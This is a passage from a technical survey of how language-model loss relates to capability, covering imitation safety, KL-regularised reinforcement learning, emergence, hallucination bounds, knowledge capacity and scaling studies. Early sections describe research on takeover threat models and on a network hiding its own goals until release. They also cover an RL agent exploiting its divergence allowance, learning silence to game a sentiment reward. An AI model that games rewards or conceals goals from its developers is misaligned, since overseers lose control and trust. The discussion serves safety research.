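All of these results assume that the developer chooses α well and that the true hypothesis is in the collection, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. The guarantee comes from the rule for asking, which an ordinary language model lacks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator, which is infinite if the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never would. Pretraining lowers the divergence in the other direction, from the data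 to the model, which can be tiny even if the model sometimes does such things.

### Is imitating people safe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even an ordinary imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. So a model that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of any human, but an advanced imitator will probably be a good one.

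Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One is that a model writing a story about a superintelligent machine might continue it by carrying out the machine's takeover. They reply that a human author could describe a takeover only in outline, so an imitation of that author would not contain a working plan. Another is that training might produce a network with its own goals that imitates people only until its developers release it. They reply that the part of the network pursuing those goals would contribute nothing to the network's predictions, so training would tend to degrade that part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the architecture.

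The argument is plausible for models that imitate well in every situation they encounter, but no loss value can establish that a model does this. The event bound allows behaviour very unlike a human's in long texts and after unusual prompts. Cohen and Hutter also restrict their claim to imitators. They consider agents far more dangerous if reinforcement learning has trained them to plan over the long term, and developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining.

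### An agent that stays close to an imitator

When developers tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise the KL divergence from the tuned model to the pretrained one. This limits how far the tuned model, or agent, can move away from imitating human text in pursuit of reward. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty restrains the agent less than one might expect.

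Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is then only 0.001 nats. An agent that always takes this action diverges from the imitator by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. An agent allowed a total divergence of B nats from the imitator can guarantee any event to which the imitator gives a probability of at least e^(−B). With 20 nats, that includes events with a probability of about two in a billion.

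The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that predicts a person's behaviour using every computable hypothesis about them, with more weight on shorter programs. Any such hypothesis can be modified by adding the instruction "after event E, do whatever earns the most reward". Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. If the instruction lengthens the program by Δ bits, the modified version keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore wait for E and then seek reward indefinitely, for a total penalty of about Δ bits. For Δ = 100, the penalty is 69 nats, and an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that allowance in about 7,000 tokens.

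The extra program is short if the reward function and the event are simple to describe, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The simplest unprecedented event still to come gets more complex as data accumulates, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

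To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, write the student's side of a conversation. They trained an agent to write the teacher's side and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to leave its turns empty. The student's replies were then empty too, and the sentiment scorer rated them as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which further silence was likely under Mixtral itself. With 10 nats, the agent produced this silence only some of the time.

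A behaviour with a 10-nat penalty has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the imitator. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training text would stay silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent's behaviour was therefore probably further from that of real teachers than from the imitator's. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untuned model over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of cases.

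The experiment shows an agent turning a small allowance into persistently unhuman behaviour, although that behaviour, silence, is far from a catastrophe. It doesn't confirm every step of the theory. In particular, it doesn't test the claim that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward is usually simple. Using the imitator that asks for help as the reference would solve the problem in theory, because an agent diverges from that imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

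### Can a model exceed the people it learned from?

The argument for safe imitation also assumes that an imitator of humans needs no more than human skill. In his 2023 post *GPTs are predictors, not imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it. In the earlier example of numbers followed by their prime factors, the writer could start with the primes and multiply them, while the model gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

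A perfect predictor would therefore do something on request that the writer could not. The event bound does not rule this out, because the correct factors do follow the product in the data. The objection shows that a low loss cannot limit a model to human skill. Real models may still not reach superhuman skill this way, because failing on such rare tokens hardly raises the average loss.

Chess provides direct evidence that models can outperform the people whose examples they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and received no board or ratings as input. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

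The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its probabilities as they are, and near zero it almost always chooses the most probable token. At 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

Suppose players in some position find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves. A model that copies these frequencies is right 40 percent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move is right every time. Lowering the temperature shifts a model's choices towards the most common move, so it acts as a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player, because its expected result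 is the average of the players' results. Lowering the temperature changes neither the parameters nor the cross-entropy loss of the original distribution, so the same network with the same loss can perform above or below the level of the best player in its training data.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to remove. The experiment as a whole still shows that a model can surpass the players it imitates by removing their errors, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

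### A chess engine with a terrible loss

A high loss does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a network can be useless at most things and still be excellent at one. Developers might more naturally hope for such proof from a high loss than from a low one, since a model that predicts text badly seems unlikely to be dangerous.

A network could give all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability on ordinary text, but compute a chess engine's move whenever the text is a record of a game. Its loss on ordinary text would be ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, the same as for random guessing, yet it would play chess better than any person. Chess engines need no knowledge of language to play this well, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A loss of 10.8 nats on ordinary text therefore puts no useful upper bound on a network's chess ability.

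A model can have a high loss on records of human chess games and still play well. Suppose each position has 31 legal moves, and a strong chess engine gives the move it rates best a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the others. If people play the engine's top move 40 percent of the time, its loss is about 4.8 nats per move, compared with 3.4 for guessing at random among the legal moves. The engine predicts human games worse than random guessing because it puts almost all its probability on moves that people often miss.

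A high average loss on correct answers doesn't prove that a model can't produce them either. If a model is almost certain of the right answer to 95 questions out of 100 and gives it a probability of e^(−100) on the other five, its average loss is 5 nats, but it gets 95 percent right. A model with a loss of 5 nats on every question would produce the right answer less than 1 percent of the time.

Ordinary pretraining is very unlikely to produce the imaginary chess network. Among models trained in similar ways, a high loss can still be good evidence of weak abilities, but it remains a statistical prediction. Other attempts to prove general limits on language models have not got much further. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates several prominent arguments in the terms of theoretical computer science and finds that even those he can state precisely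 are far from proof. He discusses a supposed proof that systems like language models cannot learn human-level language use, and thinks it shows only that some functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of them.

### Why calibrated models make false statements

Some upper limits on a model's capabilities hold, but only under assumptions about calibration, the data or the size of the network. For example, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a pretrained model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data must sometimes state falsehoods, even if its training data contain none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a more general version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* from the difficulty of distinguishing true statements from false ones.

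Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Someone mixes equal numbers of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the data, and false statements, drawn at random. The model's probabilities serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If this classifier is wrong about a share m of the mixture, the probability that the model generates a false statement is at least

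2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the data give to the accepted statements.

The proof adds up two sources of error. Every false statement that the classifier accepts contributes more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate. The true statements it rejects receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability in total. If they are more common than that in the data, a calibrated model must assign the difference to the other statements that the classifier rejects, which are all false.

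For example, a model with no information about birthdays might give all 365 dates equal probability. The classifier then rejects every statement, so m = 0.5 and δ = 0. With 364 false dates for every true one, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 percent. This model is perfectly calibrated despite its high loss, so calibration does not require good predictions, and the bound does not depend on any loss value.

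The earlier theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays. The share of facts seen once estimates how much of the source's text concerns facts missing from the training data, which the model can only guess. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that with realistic amounts of data, only this share and the model's miscalibration matter in the earlier bound. Making a model less well calibrated could therefore reduce its false statements.

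The limit assumes good calibration, many more plausible falsehoods than truths, and facts that the model can't infer from anything else. A model can avoid the limit by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating true sentences from its corpus, but Kalai and colleagues note that both kinds of model are bad at modelling the distribution of text. Post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain. The theorem therefore limits the reliability of a pretrained model's output, but does not show that a tuned model must make the same errors.

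### How much can a network know?

A network's size also limits how many unrelated facts it can store. A network with P parameters of 8 bits each has only 2^(8P) possible settings, so no training method can make it hold more than 8P bits of random facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how close real training comes to this limit. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each six random attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on short biographies of them.

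The attributes of one person contain about 47.6 bits of information. To measure how much of this a model had stored, the researchers added up its loss on the attributes alone. A model that recalls everything has zero loss on them and is counted as storing all 47.6 bits. If its total loss on a person's attributes is 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, it is counted as storing 33.2 bits. Loss measures knowledge in this case only because the researchers built the dataset and knew exactly which tokens contained the facts and how unpredictable those tokens were.

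The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the attributes of about 4.2 million people. Reducing the precision of the parameters to 8 bits did not lower this capacity, but reducing the precision to 4 bits lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without that text. They stored half as much when a special token marked the useful passages.

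The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from standard training on random facts, and other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models and gives an overall range of 2 to 4. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They assume that these texts contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge and that the model sees each fact often enough during training.

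If this capacity estimate applies, a model with one billion parameters can't store ten billion bits of unrelated facts, whatever its loss. It could still look facts up with a search tool, and a general method such as long addition lets it produce an unlimited number of correct answers without storing each one. The capacity limit also does little to prevent a model from storing any particular piece of dangerous knowledge. A page of instructions contains at most tens of thousands of bits, so even at 1 bit per parameter it would take up a tiny part of the model's capacity.

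## How closely does capability follow loss in measured models?

Researchers can also study how capability relates to loss by experiment instead of by proof. They train many models, test them all on the same tasks, and plot each model's score against its loss. Whether the points fall close to a single curve depends largely on what the researchers kept the same across models.

### Near chance until the loss reaches 2.2

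In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture for every model, so the losses are comparable. They tested the models on 12 tasks, six in each language, covering general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, ambiguous pronouns, examinations and arithmetic word problems. They trained three models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens.

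The points for all three models fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean a lower loss always came with a higher score. The researchers also read losses and scores off published plots for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Those points mostly shared a curve too, except for the largest model early in training.

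Scores rose steadily from the start on eight of the tasks, but on the other four they stayed near chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. MMLU, one of the four, has four options per question, so the models scored about 25 percent on it before that point. The others were C-Eval, which consists of exam questions in Chinese as MMLU does in English, and the GSM8K word problems in both languages. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They suspect that the four tasks behave differently because they are harder. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their corpus and tokenizer. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the study is now of interest mainly for the shape of its curves.

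### How a smooth gain can look sudden

Strict scoring can produce a similar shape even when a model improves steadily. Suppose the answer to a problem is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the grader accepts only perfect answers. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^10, or e^(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the loss per answer token.

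| Probability per token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average tokens right out of ten | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Going from five correct tokens to seven adds less than three points to the strict score, which a short test might not detect. Going from eight to nine and a half adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

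Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise in this way. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), describes the evidence. The sudden arithmetic gains of OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of accepting only perfect answers. They also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

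This can't be the whole explanation for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, so Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with two continuous measures. The probability the models gave to the correct letter also stayed near chance until the loss reached the threshold. The other measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is the score a model gets if it ignores the question and gives each option a probability of 0.25. The early improvement is therefore not evidence that the models could answer the questions.

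Changing the metric removes some sudden gains, but other tasks still have a threshold, after which scores rise gradually. For some purposes the strict score is the right one, because a program with one wrong token in ten usually won't run. Counting correct tokens lets a developer see progress earlier, but it doesn't make the program work any sooner.

### When the pretraining data stay the same

A larger study examined which training choices affect the relation between losses. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model, which has a quite different architecture, each with about 420 million parameters, and added published models. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests. The points followed a curve that Brandfonbrener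 and colleagues had proposed in 2024 after studying a single architecture:

answer loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the text, and E₂ is the lowest they can reach on the answers. K and κ are constants fitted to the data. If κ is 1, halving the gap between the text loss and E₁ also halves the gap between the answer loss and E₂. If κ is 0.5, the text gap has to shrink to a quarter of its size to halve the answer gap.

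Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially, and removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually made a minor difference, and replacing the transformer with Mamba made very little. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on downstream tasks, even if their architectures differ.

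They measured performance by the loss on correct answers, though, and this can fall without the model getting more questions right. Their Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and its probability for a wrong one rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the loss on the right answer falls by 2.3 nats but the model still chooses the wrong one.

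Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a similar regularity in actual scores. To test how far repeated or paraphrased text can replace new text when a corpus is limited, they trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some on the same text repeated up to 64 times and others with paraphrases written by another language model. They plotted average accuracy on five tasks against loss on held-out text. For tasks such as GSM8K, on which models this small score near chance, they plotted loss on the reference answers instead of accuracy. In each plot, the runs fell on one curve regardless of model size or data strategy.

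Qin and colleagues call the held-out loss a "sufficient statistic" for capability, which would mean that nothing else about a model's training helps predict its scores. This claim is stronger than their plots support, because the plots show averages over several tasks and differences on individual tasks could cancel out. All the original text also came from one corpus, and the largest models were far smaller than commercial ones.

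Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use "perplexity-capability correspondence" to mean that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if their pretraining data is the same. They mostly assume this, following Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but recommend checking it in each new project. In their own check, two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place a normalisation step followed a common trend on several easy tasks. They add that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

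### Only 18 of 46 tasks fit

Much less regular results come from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and asked whether the scores on each followed the simple form

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b,

which turns into a straight line once the loss has been put through the exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fit closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

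Loss and capability may still be related on the 61 percent of tasks classed as irregular. A task counts as irregular if its scores stay at chance and then rise, even if every model with the same loss gets the same score. The exam questions in the study by Du and colleagues would probably count as irregular for this reason.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also show that the relationship between loss and capability depends heavily on the text used to measure the loss. They compared models pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models pretrained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. When the loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored far higher at the same loss, probably because they had seen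 little code and so had a high loss on it for models of their general ability. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring the loss on code instead of web pages reversed which pretraining corpus looked better.

Small differences in the test can also matter. Ten tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them behaved differently there. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the older study but followed a clean curve in the newer one. The older study used fewer answer options, though other details also differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the newer study showed no trend because its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend was visible in the older study, which covered a wider range.

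A model with lower loss can perform worse even when the training data are the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lower pretraining loss tended to go with better performance on later tasks. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always the best choice for later tasks.

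*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) contains a similar hint, although its table of scores gives no losses. Its standard transformers had 512 layers and trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Quadrupling the highest learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, raised the MMLU score from 47.5 to 52.9 but lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, from 75.8 to 74.0. The scores could not have moved in opposite directions if loss alone determined both and both rose whenever it fell. The drop on ARC-Easy is small enough to be partly chance.

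### Same loss, different results after tuning

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced models with the same loss but different abilities. They used artificial text from three sources: a random grammar, a simple chain of hidden states, and OPT, a language model from Meta. They knew the exact probabilities behind the text, so they knew the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats for the grammar. Their models learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one, and most got very close to the minimum loss.

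To test a model, the researchers usually froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. For the artificial grammar, the classifier had to identify the grammatical symbol behind part of a sentence. They made three comparisons:

- **Training time.** After the loss had stopped falling, they kept training the same model. Its accuracy continued to rise, by 1.6 points in one experiment with the grammar and by 4.0 points in one with the hidden states.
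- **Model size.** Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The gains were 6.9 points for the grammar, 4.5 for the hidden states and 2.0 for the text from OPT.
- **Training method.** An ordinary model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204 and an accuracy of 89.9 percent on one task. A model of the same design, trained with an extra objective meant to spoil its later performance, had a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 83.1 percent.

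For the grammar, they also gave the classifier the true probabilities in place of a model's activations. A model that output these probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, but the classifier's accuracy was only 71.2 percent. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem about sorting texts relies on a classifier that gets the answer from next-word probabilities. In this experiment, an ordinary network's activations contained the answer in a more usable form than the true probabilities did, so matching the probabilities can't be the only reason pretraining helps.

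Two models that assign the same probabilities give the same answers to prompts. The differences Liu and colleagues found appear only when someone trains a classifier on a model's activations or fine-tunes the model. Their result therefore concerns what a model can do after elicitation more than what it does when prompted.

### Why flatness tracks the difference

The better models turned out to be flatter, which means that their loss rises less when someone moves their parameters slightly. At a minimum of the loss, adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter raises the loss by about

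(σ²/2) × Tr(H).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature in all directions. In one comparison, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the one trained to do badly. Noise with σ = 0.01 would raise their losses by about 0.0004 and 0.0010 nats, respectively. The ordinary model's accuracy on the task was 55.7 percent, and the other model's was 50.2 percent. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, and accuracy on another task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent.

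Ordinary training favours flat solutions because text stays unpredictable even for a perfect model. Each batch of examples differs from the average, so it still pushes the parameters after the loss has reached its minimum. The pushes are stronger where the curvature is greater, and over many steps the parameters drift towards flatter regions with the same loss. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simple training algorithm in the limit of very small steps. They also suggest why size matters. A large network can reproduce any solution of a smaller one, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat.

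To show why a flat solution should be more useful, the researchers use the example of a small network that has to fill in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network could use two neurons to compute the difference between the two numbers, or many random neurons whose contributions mostly cancel out. Both methods always find the missing bracket, but the second has a higher curvature because small changes to the parameters disturb the cancellation. The researchers prove that the flattest solution is the one that has learned to count, and that with enough examples it almost certainly transfers perfectly to measuring the imbalance in arbitrary sequences. Outside this example, they show only a correlation between flatness and later performance.

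### Do these results contradict each other?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we look at what each study held fixed and what it measured.

| Study | Pretraining data | What varied | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Same | Size, training time | Scores with prompts | One curve per task, some with thresholds |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Same, then changed | Nearly every training choice | Loss on correct answers | Only the data move the curve much |
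| Qin and colleagues | One source, repeated or paraphrased | Size, data strategy | Average scores, loss on answers | One curve |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Several corpora | Corpus, validation text, test set-up | Scores | 39% of tasks fit a simple curve |
| Liu and colleagues | Same, artificial | Size, training time, training method | Accuracy after training a classifier | Same loss, different accuracy |

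Mayilvahanan and colleagues find that the curve changes when the corpus changes. If so, we should expect the reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho describe. The two groups agree about the data and differ mainly in whether they emphasise the regularity within a corpus or the lack of it between corpora.

The two papers also make different claims about the curves. On a hypothetical task, scores might fall from 40 to 30 percent as the loss drops from 2.4 to 2.2, then rise to 60 percent at a loss of 2.0. If all models with the same loss get the same score, the loss determines the score exactly. But someone who had tested only the models with losses above 2.2 could not have predicted the rise. Lourie and Cho, who worked on both the 39 percent paper and the paper that named the correspondence, use this distinction between determining a score and predicting it to reconcile the two. *Small-Scale Experiments*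 holds that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be.

Liu's result is harder to reconcile with a close correspondence between loss and capability. Du and colleagues reply that it applies to models near the lowest possible loss, which large language models were still far from reaching, and that their own study tests prompted models without tuning. Both points are fair, but neither shows that real models with the same loss would be equally good after tuning. The weight decay experiments also use ordinary models and training settings, and they contradict the correspondence if it is supposed to be exact.

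On balance, the evidence suggests that loss predicts prompted performance well among models trained in ordinary ways on the same data, with exceptions that are usually small. In practice, developers often can't keep the data the same. Ge and colleagues point out that developers keep adjusting the mixture during development. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources but different proportions of web pages, code and mathematics. With equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

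### Measuring the loss on the tokens that matter

One remedy is to measure the loss on the answers to a task instead of on general text. Forecasters first predict this task-specific loss from the planned amount of computation, then predict the score from the loss. The loss on answers often falls steadily while the score is still at chance, so small models provide usable data. Qin and colleagues used this loss for that reason. However, a model that solves a problem correctly in different words can still have a high loss on the reference answer's wording.

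Ge and colleagues go further and give each token its own weight. Suppose the text is "So the total is 57", where each word is one token and so is the number. One model has a loss of 0.2 on each word and 2.2 on the number. Another has a loss of 0.7 on each word and 0.2 on the number. Both have an average loss of 0.6, but the first gives the correct number a probability of 0.11 and the second gives it 0.82. If the number had all the weight, the losses would be 2.2 and 0.2, which would show the difference in arithmetic.

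Their Capability Salience Vector is a list of such weights. A language model with a small additional layer assigns a weight to each token in 550 example texts, and an S-shaped curve converts the weighted loss into a predicted score. The researchers alternate between fitting the curve and adjusting the weights to make the predictions match the known scores of existing models. They tested the method on more than 50 open models and six benchmarks, fitting it on the smaller models in each family and testing it on the larger ones. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

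This is a good result, because the models came from several families with different training data, and plain average loss had failed to separate models with different scores on MMLU and BBH. But the weights come from benchmark scores, so the method works only for abilities that have a benchmark on which many models have been scored. It also has thousands of adjustable numbers and only about 50 models to fit, so it could easily find weights that fit by coincidence. Testing on larger models reduces this worry, though a model trained in a new way could still deviate from the curve.

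### Is a test score an ability?

All these studies treat a benchmark score as a measure of ability, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin question. They divide the idea that scale produces intelligence into two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis is that the loss falls as a power of the computation used in training. This could easily be false, for example if the loss stopped falling, but they consider it uninteresting unless a lower loss also means greater ability. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute this because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a larger model shows nothing new, a supporter can always say that the next one will.

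Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's deeper objection concerns measurement. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some reason to think the tests measure a common ability. Journalists have reported IQ scores for language models, but according to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the models' results do not show the correlations that would make such scores meaningful. They make a similar point about tests of understanding other minds. These tests make sense for apes because apes had a use for this ability when cooperating and competing. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, so it is unclear how to test them well.

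The objection is strong against claims that a lower loss brings more intelligence or reasoning in general, but weaker against a claim about one task. The claim "Models trained on this corpus will score above 25 percent on MMLU once their loss is below 2.2" specifies the ability, the test and the loss at which it appears, and results from the next model could refute it. Many dangerous abilities are also concrete. Testing whether a model can find security flaws in programs requires a varied set of programs and a way to check the answers, but no theory of machine intelligence. It is still difficult to show that success on those programs will carry over to others, as the case of BERT illustrates. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several metrics and publishing predictions before the experiments. They don't conclude that models lack cognitive abilities.

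### What a developer could know before a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a larger model on the same data as several smaller ones. To forecast the new model's scores, the developer needs the loss it will reach and the curve that relates loss to scores.

Predicting the loss is difficult. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the losses of larger ones. They found no usable trend when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 they accurately predicted the loss of models several times larger. Independent estimates agreed near the trained sizes but diverged further beyond them, because they gave very different values for the floor that the loss approaches. When they compared two transformer designs, their prediction of which would perform better at very large sizes depended on whether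 they assumed that both have the same floor.

A small error in the predicted loss can also produce a large error in the predicted score. In the example with ten-token answers, a predicted loss of 0.10 ± 0.03 nats per answer token corresponds to a success rate between 27 and 50 percent.

The forecast is most useful for tasks on which the smaller models already score above chance and improve steadily. The developer can then expect a score within some range, and can tell early in the run if the model is departing from the forecast. Comparing designs also takes less computation than predicting particular abilities. If two designs train on the same data, the one that reaches a given loss with less computation is probably the better choice, whatever abilities come with that loss. These experiments can be very small, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much computation as about 65,000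 runs with 4 million.

The curve gives no such help for tasks still at chance. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All 28 stayed close to chance on the exam questions and word problems. A developer with only these results could not have known that scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2, or that they would rise at all. Even the curves for easier tasks may shift if the next run uses a new mixture of data. Developers have no curve for a dangerous ability that nobody has tested.

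Even an accurate forecast covers only the pretrained model. Du and colleagues note that tuning a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on unfamiliar tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

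## What do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and extra compute at run time add?

Developers measure pretraining loss before they finish building the system that people will use. They then post-train the network and add software that lets it reason at length, keep notes or attempt a problem many times. Any of these steps can change what the system can do, and repeated attempts can do so without changing any of the network's parameters.

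### Many attempts at one question

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question and a grader, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof, picks the best one. This works only if a good answer is probable enough to appear within N attempts, and that probability can differ enormously between two models with the same loss.

Suppose every question in a test has one right answer, which is also the only answer in the data. Model A gives each right answer a probability of e^(−2), or 0.135. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 1 on nine questions out of ten, and a probability of e^(−20), about one in 485 million, on the tenth. Both models have a KL divergence of 2 nats from the data. With one attempt per question, model A gets 13.5 percent right and model B gets 90 percent. With 50 attempts per question, model A gets 99.9 percent right at least once,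 and model B still gets 90 percent.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe this difference with what they call the coverage profile. With p for the probabilities in the data and q for the model's, it is

Cov_N = P[p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a question and y is a complete answer drawn from the data. Cov_N is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they have in the data. Despite the name, a low value is good. The KL divergence is the mean of ln(p/q), and the coverage profile is the upper tail of the same distribution. For model A, ln(p/q) is always 2, so Cov_10 is zero. For model B, it is 20 on a tenth of the questions, so Cov_10 is 0.1, and the profile stays at 0.1 until N passes 485 million.

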